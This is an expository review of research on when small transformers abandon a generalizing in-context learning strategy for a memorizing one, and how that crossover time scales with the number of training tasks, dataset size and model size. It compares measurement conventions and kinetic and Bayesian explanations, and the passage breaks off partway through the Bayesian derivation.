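# How the time at which one neural network strategy overtakes another scales with data and model size

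## The two strategies, the switch between them, and how its time is measured

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs on the training data are from the correct ones. A network can often reach a low loss in more than one way, and it can switch from one to another partway through training.

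The best-studied case concerns the transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models. When a small transformer trains on a limited set of tasks, it often first learns a rule that also works on tasks outside the set. Later in the same run, with nothing changed in the data, it drifts to a method that depends on having memorized the set, and it gets worse at new tasks. Researchers call this appearance and later loss of a strategy transience. (Grokking, a better-known switch, runs the other way, from memorizing to generalizing.)

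The crossover time, t_x, is the training step at which the later strategy starts to describe the network better than the earlier one, which is a general rule. It grows with the number of tasks in the training set, but researchers disagree about how fast and why. If t_x becomes infinite at some finite number of tasks, training on enough tasks preserves the general rule permanently. If t_x only follows a power law, it stays finite for any number of tasks, so long enough training will always replace the rule with the later strategy.

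### Linear regression with K fixed tasks

The switch is easiest to follow in linear regression, because one can write down both strategies exactly. A task is a hidden vector w of D numbers. A sequence consists of N pairs (x, y), where x is a random vector and y = w·x plus noise of variance σ². The network reads the pairs in order and predicts each y from its x and the pairs before it. It never receives w, so it has to infer the task from the examples in its input while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning.

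In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used D = 8, N = 16 and σ² = 0.25. Before training, they drew K task vectors from a standard normal distribution and kept them fixed. Each training sequence used one of these vectors, picked at random, with new inputs and noise. No sequence repeats, so the network can memorize only the list of tasks.

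Someone who knows only that tasks come from a normal distribution can do no better than ridge regression, which estimates the task as

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the inputs so far and y holds their outputs. This is least squares with a pull towards zero, and the training tasks appear nowhere in it. It is the generalizing predictor. Someone who knows that only the K vectors w₁, …, w_K ever occur should instead take a weighted average of them:

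ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

The memorizing predictor gives more weight to training tasks that better fit the pairs seen so far. Both this predictor and ridge regression compute Bayesian posterior means, and they differ only in the prior. Ridge regression uses a bell curve over all possible vectors, while the memorizing predictor puts equal weight on each of the K training tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) extends both definitions to other kinds of task, using a sum over the training tasks for the memorizing predictor and an integral over the distribution that produced them for the other.

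A small example shows how the two predictors differ. Let D = 1, let the two training tasks be w = 1 and w = −1, and keep σ² = 0.25. The true task is w = 1, and the only pair so far is x = 1, y = 0.5, so the noise was −0.5. Ridge regression predicts 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. The memorizing predictor puts 98% of its weight on w = 1 and 2% on w = −1, so it predicts 0.96. Averaged over the noise, the squared error after one such pair is 0.20 for ridge regression and about 0.07 for the memorizing predictor. This difference is a small-scale version of the loss gap, ΔL.

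Suppose the task is a new one, w = 0.2, and both predictors receive ten pairs at x = 1 whose noise averages to zero. Ridge regression gives 0.195, while the memorizing predictor gives 1.00, the nearest task on its list. After a single pair with y = 0.2, the memorizing predictor would have given 0.66, so the extra examples made its estimate worse.

The gap narrows as K grows, because many random points cover the space almost as well as the bell curve does. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues note in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) that for any given input, the memorizing estimate converges to the ridge estimate as K goes to infinity. For every finite K, though, specializing still lowers the training loss. The two estimates differ most early in a sequence, when there are fewer pairs than dimensions and the prior still matters.

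Carroll and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights at many values of K. With very few tasks, the network approached the memorizing predictor directly. With 16 to 128 tasks, it first approached ridge regression, then moved away and ended near the memorizing predictor. Runs with 182 and 256 tasks ended between the two. With 362 or more, the network approached ridge regression and was still near it when training stopped.

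### Item-label classification and Markov chains

Two other test beds recur in the literature. One is item-label classification, which dates back to Chan and colleagues (2022). *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) simplified it. Each of K items is a random vector with a fixed random label, +1 or −1. The network reads 100 items with their labels, then one more item without its label. That item is always a copy of one of the 100, so the network can find the match and read off its label. This is in-context learning, and it works even for items that were not in the training set. The network can also recall the label from its weights, which is in-weight learning and works only for the K training items. K here counts item-label pairs, so its values are not comparable with those in regression.

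A Markov chain produces a string of symbols in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, drew K random tables of these probabilities for ten symbols, with K between 4 and 2,048, and trained two-layer transformers to continue strings of length 512. The generalizing predictor counts pairs of adjacent symbols in the string so far. After symbol i it gives symbol j the probability (1 + c_ij)/(10 + c_i), where c_ij is the number of times j has followed i and c_i is the number of times any symbol has. The memorizing predictor averages the predictions of the K tables, weighting each by how well it fits the string so far. Each predictor also has a cruder version that uses only the frequencies of single symbols, which makes four strategies in all. Wurgaft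 and colleagues simplified the set-up to balls drawn from one of K urns, where there are only single-symbol frequencies to learn.

### How the switch came to light

Raventós and colleagues studied where a network ends up more than how it gets there. They found a task diversity threshold, which lay between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks for an eight-layer transformer. Below the threshold, more training sequences per task moved the network towards the memorizing predictor. Above it, more sequences moved the network towards ridge regression, even though a lower training loss was possible. In the same month, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, described the switch itself in regression and named it forgetting. For K from 2⁷ to 2¹¹, the loss on new tasks fell until it matched that of ridge regression, then rose again.

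*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports the same thing in item-label classification, using 1,600 classes of handwritten characters. In-context accuracy rose to a peak and then decayed while the training loss kept falling. The decay was surprising because copying from the input was enough to solve every training sequence. Chan and colleagues had used identical settings a year earlier but missed the decay because they stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak. Most of the new runs went to 50 million. Park and colleagues then charted which strategy the network uses at each combination of K and training time. At medium K, their transformers began with a memorizing strategy, moved to the generalizing predictor, and slowly returned to memorizing.

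It remains unclear whether the switch really stops happening beyond the threshold. Raventós and colleagues thought it did, because training a smaller model four times as long, to two million steps, did not change its threshold. But Wurgaft and colleagues saw their networks move slowly towards the memorizing predictor even at high K. If t_x grows steeply with K, training four times as long is a weak test, and the 2023 evidence is about equally consistent with a very late switch and no switch at all.

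### Which moment counts as the switch

The switch is gradual, often taking a large part of the run, and researchers have dated it to quite different points along the way. To compare these points, suppose the network's output is a blend, with a share m from the memorizing predictor and 1 − m from the generalizing one, and m rises gradually from 0 to 1. This is close to the truth, since Park and colleagues could reproduce their networks' predictions almost perfectly as a weighted sum of the four strategies. With squared error, the blend's training loss is (1 − m)²ΔL above the memorizing predictor's, and its loss on new tasks exceeds that of ridge regression by an amount proportional to m². Both results hold because each predictor is optimal for its own set of tasks.

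Wurgaft and colleagues date the switch at its midpoint. They measure the distance d from the network's predictions h to the generalizing predictor G and to the memorizing predictor M, and combine the two into a relative distance:

d_rel = ½ (1 + [d(h, G) − d(h, M)] / d(G, M))

The relative distance d_rel is 0 at the generalizing predictor and 1 at the memorizing one, and t_x is the step at which it reaches 0.5. With ordinary Euclidean distance, d_rel for a blend equals m. At t_x, the training loss has already covered three quarters of the gap. Computing d_rel requires a formula for each predictor, and the result means little early in training, when the network resembles neither predictor and can be equally far from both.

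*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026), which works with Markov chains, puts the switch earlier, at the step where the training loss falls below the loss of the best generalizing predictor. A network must memorize something to reach a loss that low. In the blend picture, the loss crosses this threshold as soon as m rises above zero. A real network implements the generalizing predictor imperfectly, and memorization must first make up for that shortfall, so the crossing comes slightly later.

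The minimum of the loss on new tasks also marks the start of the switch. Panwar and colleagues use this measure, as do Carroll and colleagues. Raventós and colleagues use a close relative, the step at which the network's predictions are closest to those of ridge regression. Until the minimum, learning the general rule lowers the loss on new tasks faster than memorization raises it, and afterwards memorization has the larger effect. If the loss never starts to rise, the minimum is the last step of the run. This happened to Raventós and colleagues above 2¹⁰ tasks, where the recorded time was two million steps because training ended there.

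For diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, the usual sign of the switch is that the model copies training images. There are no tasks here, and the quantity that varies is the dataset size n. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained such models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. At intervals they generated 10,000 images and counted one as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. The fraction of copies stays at zero for a long time and then rises quickly. The losses on training and held-out images diverge earlier, by a consistent lag, because a model has to overfit a good deal before it reproduces whole training images.

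In item-label classification, researchers measure each strategy by its accuracy on special test sequences. Nguyen and Reddy use sequences of new items, which only copying from the input can solve, and sequences of familiar items with the matching copy left out, where only recall helps. Singh and colleagues use much the same tests, and describe the in-context curve by the height of its peak, the step at which the peak begins and the slope of the decay. Getting a single switch time from such curves requires choosing a level, say halfway between the peak and chance, and the time changes with the level chosen. Accuracy also depends only on which label scores highest, so a strategy can weaken for a long time before its accuracy falls. One curve falls while the other rises, and they may cross their levels at different times. In the main experiment of Singh and colleagues, recall improved very slowly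 on its own test, partly because sequences without a match never occurred in training.

These choices can affect the scaling exponent, the power a in a fitted law of the form time ∝ size^a. Raventós and colleagues used the closest approach to ridge regression as their marker and fitted roughly K^0.47. Wurgaft and colleagues used the midpoint and found growth faster than K in the urn task. The tasks and networks also differ, so the definition need not be the whole reason. But the closest approach comes when memorization begins to have a noticeable effect, and the midpoint comes when it is halfway to taking over. The time between these two points need not grow at the same rate as the time before the first.

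### Where the clock starts and what it counts

Most studies count from the first step of training. Gibson and colleagues count from the onset of the generalizing phase, which in their set-up hardly depends on K once K is large enough for the phase to appear. Counting from the start of training adds this nearly constant offset to the switch time, which bends a power law on a log-log plot. Suppose the generalizing phase begins at step 1,000 and the switch follows 10 × K steps later, an exact power law with exponent 1. Counted from the start of training, the switch comes at step 1,100 for K = 10, at 2,000 for K = 100 and at 11,000 for K = 1,000. A fit to the lower two points gives an exponent of 0.26, and a fit to the upper two gives 0.74.

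The error can also go in the other direction. Bonnaire and colleagues count from the start of training and find that copying begins after about 300n steps, while good images appear after about 100,000 steps regardless of n. Subtracting those 100,000 steps raises the local exponent at n = 1,000 from 1 to 1.5. Counting from the start measures how fast an untrained network comes to memorize, while counting from when good images appear measures how long the general rule survives, so an exponent for one should not be used to test a claim about the other.

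The unit of time also matters, and it can be steps, examples seen (steps times the batch size B, the number of examples per step) or passes over the data (examples seen divided by n). For regression, examples seen appears to be the natural unit, because Raventós and colleagues found that doubling the batch size and doubling the number of steps had very similar effects. When every sequence is new, there are no passes to count, but one can count the sequences seen from each task, which is t_xB/K at the crossover. If the crossover time in steps grows with the number of tasks with an exponent of 1, this count stays the same as tasks are added. With an exponent of 0.47 the count falls, so a network trained on more tasks switches away from ridge regression after seeing fewer sequences from each.

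With a finite dataset, the meaning of a result can depend on whether time is measured in steps or in passes through the data. At a fixed batch size, a crossover time in steps that is proportional to the dataset size n is a constant number of passes, about 150,000 at B = 512 in the experiment of Bonnaire and colleagues. The reason could simply be that a model copies an image once it has trained on it often enough. Bonnaire and colleagues ruled this out by using the whole dataset in every step, so that one step is one pass, and found that the time in steps still grew in proportion to n. Measured in passes, the crossover time therefore scales with n with an exponent of 0 at a fixed batch size and 1 when every step uses the whole dataset. Only the second result shows that a larger dataset delays copying even when the model has trained on every image equally often.

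### Four accounts of the delay

There are four explanations of how t_x grows. On the kinetic account, developed by Nguyen and Reddy, separate parts of the network memorize and generalize simultaneously at different speeds, and memorizing takes longer when there is more to memorize. On the Bayesian account, which Wurgaft and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues hold in different forms, the simpler generalizing predictor leads until the data provide enough evidence for the memorizing predictor to outweigh that predictor's greater complexity. On the capacity account, a network of a given size can store only so many tasks, so t_x rises sharply as K nears that limit, and no switch happens beyond it. On the spectral account, which Bonnaire and colleagues propose for diffusion models, there are no rival strategies. The network learns a single solution, from broad features to fine detail, and it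 learns the detail specific to the training examples last, which happens later when there are more examples.

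## The kinetic account: memorizing takes longer when there is more to memorize

On the kinetic account, whether a network copies from its input or recalls from its weights depends on which it learns faster. Nguyen and Reddy worked this out for item-label classification, using a transformer small enough to analyse on paper. Its one attention layer compares the final item with the 100 labelled items before it, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain feedforward network, turns the result into a prediction. The network only memorized when the training set had far fewer than about 10,000 item-label pairs. With far more, it always learned to copy the label of the matching item, abruptly and after a long plateau at chance level.

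### Two parts whose outputs add

To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy assumed that the MLP does all the recalling and the attention layer all the copying, and that the network adds their two logits. A logit is a score whose sign gives the predicted label and whose size gives the confidence. If x is the final item, and xⱼ and ℓⱼ are the items and labels before it, the total is

z = z_MLP(x) + w Σⱼ aⱼℓⱼ, with aⱼ proportional to exp(β xⱼ·x)

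The number β sets how sharply attention focuses on the matching item, and w sets how much weight that item's label gets. Both start near zero. At first, attention spreads evenly over the context, and its output is close to the average of 100 random labels, which carries almost no information about the right one.

Let q be the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label. It is ½ at the start and falls to 0 as the MLP memorizes the training set. Early in training, β and w grow at approximately these rates:

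dw/dt = (q/N) e^β

dβ/dt = (q/N) w e^β

The factor 1/N appears because the matching item starts with only 1/N of the attention, and the factor q appears because examples the MLP already gets right leave the attention layer nothing to correct. As β and w grow, their growth also speeds up, which explains the long plateau and the sudden rise. At this stage the MLP affects the attention layer, but the attention layer removes so little of the loss that the MLP memorizes as if it were alone.

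Dividing one equation by the other gives w² = 2(β − β₀), where β₀ is the starting value of β and w starts at zero. Substituting this into the second equation and integrating until β becomes very large gives the condition for copying to form:

2∫q dt = √(2π) N e^(−β₀)

The left side increases by one unit per unit of training time while q = ½, and more slowly as the MLP memorizes. Copying forms when the left side reaches the value on the right, the formation time T_form. For N = 100 and β₀ = 0, T_form is about 250, in units proportional to training steps. If the items are new at every step, there is nothing to memorize, so the left side never slows and copying forms at exactly T_form.

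With a finite training set, the clock may stop before it gets that far. The furthest it can go is the whole integral of 2q over training, which serves as the memorization time, T_mem. Copying appears only if T_form is less than T_mem. Nguyen and Reddy knew of no theory that gives T_mem for such a network, so they trained the MLP on its own with between 500 and 50,000 pairs. They found that T_mem grows as K^0.7. Setting the two times equal gives the task diversity at which copying first appears:

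K* ∝ N^(1/0.7) e^(−β₀/0.7)

Doubling the context length doubles T_form, and K then has to grow 2.7-fold for T_mem to double as well.

The same integral can distinguish a race between memorizing and copying from a lack of storage. If the MLP cannot store all K pairs, q levels off above zero, the integral grows without limit, and copying always forms eventually. In Nguyen and Reddy's measurements, q fell fast enough for the integral to stay finite at every K, so storage does not set their threshold. Very uneven data can also keep the integral growing, because some items are too rare for the network to finish memorizing. This fits Chan and colleagues' 2022 finding that skewed data favour in-context learning.

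### Tests of the threshold

Nguyen and Reddy then went back to the full transformer, where nothing forces the two parts to stay separate. At each of several context lengths, they trained networks with many values of K and took K* to be the midpoint of the rise in copying accuracy. The theory predicts that K* grows as a power of N, with an exponent of 1/0.7, or 1.43. They measured an exponent of 1.41.

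In another set of runs, they drew new items at every step so that there was nothing to memorize, and used about 100 random initializations at each context length. The median time for copying to form was proportional to N, as predicted. A few runs took far longer than the median, which also fits the theory because the factor e^(−β₀) turns an ordinary spread in β₀ into a lopsided spread in time.

Near the threshold, the outcome depends on chance. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 seeds there. At K = 9,666, networks either learned to copy early or had still not learned when training ended after about 450,000 steps, with few learning in between. This split arises because the clock runs fast at first and then levels off, so a network that has not reached T_form early is unlikely to reach it at all. A shortage of storage would affect every seed alike, so it does not readily explain the split.

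A less obvious prediction is that copying is harder to learn when the labels in every context are balanced. Normally the number of +1 labels varies between sequences, and a context with more of them is slightly more likely to have +1 as its answer. Even unfocused attention therefore helps a little, which pushes w in the right direction. If every context has exactly 50 labels of each kind, this push disappears, and β and w can both drift the wrong way. When Nguyen and Reddy trained about 20 seeds at each K on such data, many more runs failed to learn copying, and the threshold rose greatly.

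The close match between 1.41 and 1.43 supports the idea of a race, but the 0.7 was measured and remains unexplained. The match also requires T_form to be proportional to N, which is not true in general. In the Markov chain task, the general strategy relies on an induction head, a pair of attention layers that finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and retrieves what followed them. Gibson and colleagues derived a formation time that grows as N/log N when the network trains only on the last prediction in each string, and as N/(log N)² when it trains on all of them. Experiments with plain gradient descent matched this scaling. But when the network trained on all predictions with AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradients, the formation time hardly depended on N. The predicted scaling also failed with rotary position encoding, a common way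 of representing the order of symbols. There may still be a race in these cases, but K* need not grow as N^1.43.

### Changing the speed of one circuit

Gibson and colleagues found a similar lower threshold for Markov chains, at about 94 chains. Below it, the network starts with single-symbol frequencies and goes directly to memorizing. Above it, an induction head forms and the network learns the generalizing predictor. In 64 runs with different seeds at K = 94, the head either formed early or had not formed after 50,000 steps.

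Their explanation also assumes a gate that mixes the two circuits' predictions, giving a share θ to the generalizing circuit and 1 − θ to the memorizing one. Training increases the share of whichever circuit currently assigns the correct symbol a higher probability. Each circuit's gradient is proportional to its share, so as one circuit's share grows, it learns faster and the other learns more slowly. An early lead can therefore determine which circuit dominates the prediction, even if the slower one would eventually have predicted better.

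Gibson and colleagues tested this by changing the speed of one circuit at a time, with four seeds per condition. They slowed the generalizing circuit by cutting the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous symbol by a factor of ten, and trained ten times as long to compensate. This raised the threshold about twofold. They sped up memorization by giving the second MLP a learned vector identifying the chain that had produced each string, which raised the threshold about tenfold. Runs at small and large K confirmed that each change mainly affected its intended circuit.

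The change to the gradient is the stronger evidence. It alters the course of training but not the network's output for any given set of weights, so the network can store and compute as much as before. If storage alone set the threshold, there would be no reason for it to move. Supplying the chain's identity, however, also means the network no longer has to infer it from the string, so part of the tenfold rise in the threshold could come from an easier problem. If memorization time grew as K^0.7 here too, a twofold rise would mean that the induction head took 1.6 times as long to form, and a tenfold rise would mean that memorization was five times faster. Comparing these factors with the measured times would be a stricter test than checking only the direction of the change.

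A lower threshold of this kind determines whether the network learns the general rule at all, and so whether it can later switch away from it. (Gibson and colleagues attribute a separate upper threshold, near 7,000 chains, to limited storage.) The crossover time depends on what happens after the network has learned the rule.

### Why the general rule fades

In item-label classification, copying solves every training sequence, so the network cannot lower its errors much by giving it up. Nguyen and Reddy explain the loss of copying by weight decay, the penalty that shrinks weights during training. Once copying has formed, attention picks out the right item almost perfectly, and only its strength w still matters. The loss is then approximately

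c e^(−w) + ½ r w²

where r is the weight decay on w, and c measures how much loss the MLP would leave without help from attention. More exactly, c is the average of e^(−φ), where φ is the MLP's logit in favour of the correct label. It starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as the MLP memorizes. The first term rewards a large w and the second penalizes it. They balance when

w e^w = c/r

When r = 0.001 and c = 0.5, w e^w has to equal 500, so w is about 4.7. Once c has fallen to 0.001, w e^w has to equal only 1, so w is 0.57. At c = 0.0001, w is 0.09 and copying has almost disappeared. As the MLP memorizes more, attention has less to correct, so the penalty leaves it weaker.

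Nguyen and Reddy place the loss of copying at the point where c is about as small as r, but accuracy on new items could fall much sooner. The MLP also produces a logit for each new item, with a random sign, and the network answers reliably only while attention's logit, w, is larger. For a rough estimate, suppose the MLP's logits have the same size for all items, old and new, which is then −ln c. At c = 0.5, the MLP's logit has size 0.7 and attention's is 4.7. The two are equal, at about 2.9, when c has fallen to 0.054. At c = 0.001, the MLP's logit has size 6.9 and attention's is 0.57, so the network gets about half of all new items wrong.

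Copying also slows the memorization that would replace it. Once copying has formed, the gradient that reaches the MLP contains the same factor e^(−w), which is about 1/107 at w = 4.7, so memorization continues at around a hundredth of its former speed. This is compatible with the slow drift towards the memorizing predictor that Wurgaft and colleagues saw at high K in regression. With 256 and 512 tasks, the network's distance to the memorizing predictor appeared to shrink faster than its distance to the generalizing predictor.

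One test of this picture compares the losses on two kinds of sequence as copying fades. On new items, the loss should be about e^(−w). On a familiar item with its match left out, attention settles on some other item, whose label is right half the time, and the average loss should be about w/2. For w = 4.7, the two losses are 0.009 and 2.3. Whatever the value of w, the loss on familiar items should be −½ times the logarithm of the loss on new ones. The runs in which copying faded followed this relationship closely.

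Nguyen and Reddy also varied the weight decay on the attention layer. Stronger weight decay made copying fade earlier, as the equation implies. Very strong weight decay prevented copying from forming, and with very weak weight decay it lasted through the end of the run. In the theory, w grows indefinitely without weight decay, and copying never fades. Copying faded in the one-layer transformer only when they penalized the attention layer more than the MLP. In the simplified model, they used 10⁻³ for attention and 10⁻¹⁰ for the MLP. Training normally applies one weight decay value to the whole network, which may also slow memorization. Nguyen and Reddy say the effects are then hard to separate, so their explanation is less certain for the larger transformers in which Singh and colleagues first saw copying fade.

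They give no closed formula for t_x against K, though their equations suggest a rough law. With r fixed, copying gives way once c falls to a certain level. Neither that level nor the factor by which copying slows memorization depends on K, so K affects t_x only through the time the MLP needs to memorize. If that time still grew as K^0.7 at this late stage, t_x would grow as K^0.7 too. This is an extrapolation, because T_mem adds up the error over training and so mostly reflects the period when many items are still unlearned. The crossover depends on c, which the last and least well memorized items dominate, and their number may grow differently with K.

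### When recall becomes more accurate than copying

In other tasks, memorizing does lower the training loss. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different group from the Chan and colleagues of 2022, analyse this case in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*. Their model contains a predictor that recalls, a predictor that copies, and a gate that picks whichever has the lower expected error on each input.

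Recall improves with every sighting of an item. After s sightings of an item whose label can take C values, its expected loss is above the best possible by about

((C − 1)/2) · ln(s)/s

or less. Copying has no such steady improvement. If the context contains examples with other labels, the copying predictor, which averages over the context, always gives them some weight, and its loss cannot fall below a certain floor. Take two possible labels, a context of eight examples with one irrelevant label among them, and typical values for the other constants. The floor is then about 0.02, and the bound on recall drops below it after about 120 sightings. From then on the gate should prefer recall, provided that the labels themselves contain little noise.

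A real network cannot directly observe expected errors. But each new training example tests both predictors before the network learns from it, and Chan and colleagues prove that standard gradient methods can learn a nearly optimal gate from these test results.

This argument suggests a simple law for the crossover time. If K classes occur equally often and the batch size is B, each class has had tB/K sightings after t steps. If recall wins after a fixed number of sightings s*, then

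t_x = s*K/B

and the crossover time is proportional to K. With s* = 120 and B = 128, it would be about 940 steps for 1,000 classes and 9,400 for 10,000. Chan and colleagues do not state this law. It follows from their argument only if s* does not depend on K, as in their model, which stores each item separately.

Their experiments agree qualitatively with the argument. They trained two-layer transformers on five common and five rare classes, with 90% of the examples from the common ones. As the training set grew from 64 to about a million examples, in-context learning disappeared first for the common classes and later for the rare ones. With 95 rare classes instead of five, each rare class appeared 19 times less often, and in-context learning persisted up to larger training-set sizes. When the inputs were very noisy, recall stayed unreliable and in-context learning did not fade at any training-set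 size. All runs lasted 50,000 steps and differed in the amount of data, so they show how the outcome depends on dataset size but do not measure a crossover time within a run.

### How quickly networks memorize

The linear law is a useful baseline for measurements of memorization speed. If the number of presentations per item scales as K^p, the number of steps at a fixed batch size scales as K^(1+p), so the linear law is the case p = 0. Nguyen and Reddy's K^0.7 is for steps at a fixed batch size of 128, so p = −0.3, which means that each item needs about half as many presentations when there are ten times as many items.

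Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, also found the surprising result that unrelated items make each other easier to memorize. They trained convolutional networks on between 3,125 and 50,000 small photographs from ten classes. In one condition they gave the photographs random labels, so the network had to memorize every image, and the number of images, n, corresponds to K. The number of passes over the data needed for 95% training accuracy followed the formula a + b/n, with a = 34.7 for random labels and b between 72,000 and 78,000. One pass presents each image once, so larger datasets needed fewer presentations per image. The same happened when they replaced the photographs with random pixels, so the effect does not require the images to have anything in common.

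At their batch size of 108, this corresponds to

steps = (an + b)/108

or about 700 steps plus a third of a step for each image with a random label. In these units, the formula describes a fixed starting cost and a linear law. On a log-log plot its slope is an/(an + b), which rises from 0.59 at 3,125 images to 0.96 at 50,000. Nguyen and Reddy's exponent of 0.7 lies between these values, but a starting cost alone is unlikely to explain it. Over their hundredfold range of K, a fixed cost plus a linear term with an average slope of 0.7 would have a local slope rising from about 0.24 to 0.97, and they found that a single power law fits.

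Attri and Guth trained one network per setting and offer their formula only as a description. They found that the reduction in passes depends on the training procedure. With a fixed batch size, a network trained on a larger dataset gets more updates before it sees the same image again. When they increased the batch size and learning rate in proportion to n, networks still memorized random labels in fewer passes on larger datasets. But with random pixels, the networks given a quarter or more of the data failed to memorize it within 100 passes.

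Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, report a much larger reduction. They trained transformers on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits, with the k-th most common string appearing in proportion to 1/k. Rarer strings needed fewer presentations before the network predicted 90% of their bits. The number of presentations needed fell as k^−0.7 in networks with twelve layers and as k^−0.85 in networks with one.

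These exponents look like Nguyen and Reddy's 0.7 but measure something else. The number of steps it takes to memorize a string is the number of presentations it needs divided by its frequency, so it grows with the string's rank k as k^0.3 for twelve layers and k^0.15 for one. For example, the string of rank 1,000 is 100 times rarer than the string of rank 10, but a twelve-layer network needs 25 times fewer presentations to memorize it, so memorizing it takes only four times as many steps.

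The reason is that the networks get better at memorizing as they train. When all the strings were replaced after 40,000 steps, accuracy dropped to chance but recovered much faster than it had first risen. The largest one-layer network then memorized some strings after a single presentation. Much of the improvement seems to come from the attention layers, which learn a way of encoding strings that also works for new ones. Based on the exponents, the amount memorized per step is estimated to grow as a power of training time t, between about t² and t⁶.

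This rate gives a rough estimate of how memorization time would grow with K if all strings were equally common. For twelve layers, the total amount memorized by time t grows as about t^3.3, and the total needed grows in proportion to K, so the time grows as K^0.3. For one layer, it grows as K^0.15. These exponents are inferred by assuming that memorization speeds up in the same way when all strings are equally common. They may also not apply to the crossover, because these networks had nothing to learn except how to memorize. In a transformer that has already learned a general rule, the attention layers are used for that rule, and it is unclear whether they would develop the same encoding.

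The number of presentations per item can also increase. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on random labels and measured how many passes they needed for 99% training accuracy. The result depended almost entirely on f, the information in the labels as a fraction of the network's estimated storage capacity:

passes ≈ 12.07 e^(11.1f)

The fit covers values of f from 0.018 to 0.51, over which the number of passes rises from about 15 to 3,600. For a given network, f is proportional to n, so at a fixed batch size the local exponent of steps in n is 1 + 11.1f, which rises from 1.2 to 6.7 over this range. Diffusion models are closer to the linear law. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (Wang, Finn and Liu, 2026) reports a fit of n^1.14 for the step at which copies of training examples appear.

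The table gives the results in common units, assuming a fixed batch size and items that occur equally often.

| Study | What the network memorizes | Exponent for steps | Exponent for presentations per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Reddy | Labels of random items | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Attri and Guth | Random labels of photographs | 0.59 to 0.96 | −0.41 to −0.04 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, twelve layers | Random bit strings | 0.3 (inferred) | −0.7 (inferred) |
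| Nguyen and colleagues, one layer | Random bit strings | 0.15 (inferred) | −0.85 (inferred) |
| Song and Ye | Random labels of short sequences | 1.2 to 6.7 | 0.2 to 5.7 |

The studies use different criteria for memorization, but this can hardly explain exponents that range from 0.15 to 6.7. Memorization speed has no single exponent, so the kinetic account does not predict one for the crossover time. But a network has to see an item at least once to memorize it, so the number of presentations per item cannot keep falling as K grows. If the crossover requires the network to memorize a fixed share of the training set, t_x must eventually grow at least in proportion to K, and an exponent below 1 can hold only over a limited range of K.

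The number of training steps can grow much faster than this as a network fills up. By Song and Ye's formula, doubling the number of examples from a quarter to half of a network's capacity multiplies the number of steps by 32. In a training run of ordinary length, this rise would be hard to distinguish from a threshold beyond which the network never switches.

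## The Bayesian account: the switch comes when better fit outweighs greater complexity

The Bayesian account explains the switch by which strategy is more probable given the data seen so far, rather than by the speeds of two circuits, as the kinetic account does. Memorizing always fits the training tasks better, so fit alone can't explain why the general rule comes first. But Bayesian reasoning also includes each hypothesis's prior probability, which is usually higher for simpler hypotheses such as the general rule. That initial advantage stays the same size while memorizing's advantage in fit grows with every sequence, so memorizing eventually overtakes the general rule. Wurgaft and colleagues turned this idea into a formula for the crossover time.

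### Deriving the crossover time

Treat the two predictors as rival explanations of the training data, M for memorizing and G for generalizing. By Bayes' rule, the log odds between them are

log [P(M | data) / P(G | data)] = log [P(data | M) / P(data | G)] + log [P(M) / P(G)]

The log odds of the more complex predictor over the simpler one start at −ΔC, the logarithm of the ratio of their prior probabilities, where ΔC is the difference in their complexity. The ratio of the probabilities they give the data measures their relative fit. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, each new sequence adds ΔL to the log odds on average, where ΔL is the difference in their average loss per sequence. After n sequences the log odds are on average nΔL − ΔC, and an ideal learner switches when they reach zero, at n = ΔC/ΔL.

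Suppose the urn task has 64 urns with eight types of ball, and each sequence is 128 draws from one urn. The generalizing predictor has to estimate eight proportions from scratch, so its loss is about 9 nats per sequence higher than if the urn were known. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) The memorizing predictor only has to identify the urn, which adds at most ln 64, or 4.2 nats. The difference, ΔL, is therefore about 4.8 nats per sequence. Storing 64 urns with eight 32-bit numbers each takes 16,384 bits, or about 11,400 nats. An ideal learner would switch after about 11,400/4.8 ≈ 2,400 sequences, which is 37 training steps at a batch size of 64.

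Real networks learn much less from each sequence. To account for this, Wurgaft and colleagues assume that after t steps the training loss exceeds its final value by A/t^α. Adding up this excess over training gives a total proportional to t^(1−α). They divide the total by the loss that an ideal learner would remove in one update, and call the result the effective number of samples, γt^(1−α). With α = 0.5, a hundred times as many steps provide only ten times as much evidence. The model treats γ as a constant, although in the derivation γ contains the predictor's loss, which differs between the two predictors and changes with K.

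The other assumption is that training favours simple predictors. In algorithmic information theory, the complexity of a predictor is the length b, in bits, of the shortest program that implements it, and its prior probability is proportional to 2^(−b). No algorithm can compute b in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimate it by file compression. They take the Python code for each predictor, add any tables it needs, such as the list of urns, and run four standard compression programs on the bundle. The smallest resulting file gives b. Because a transformer may find a predictor easier or harder to implement than the file size suggests, they raise b to a fitted power β. (This β has nothing to do with the sharpness of attention in the kinetic account.) The complexity gap is then

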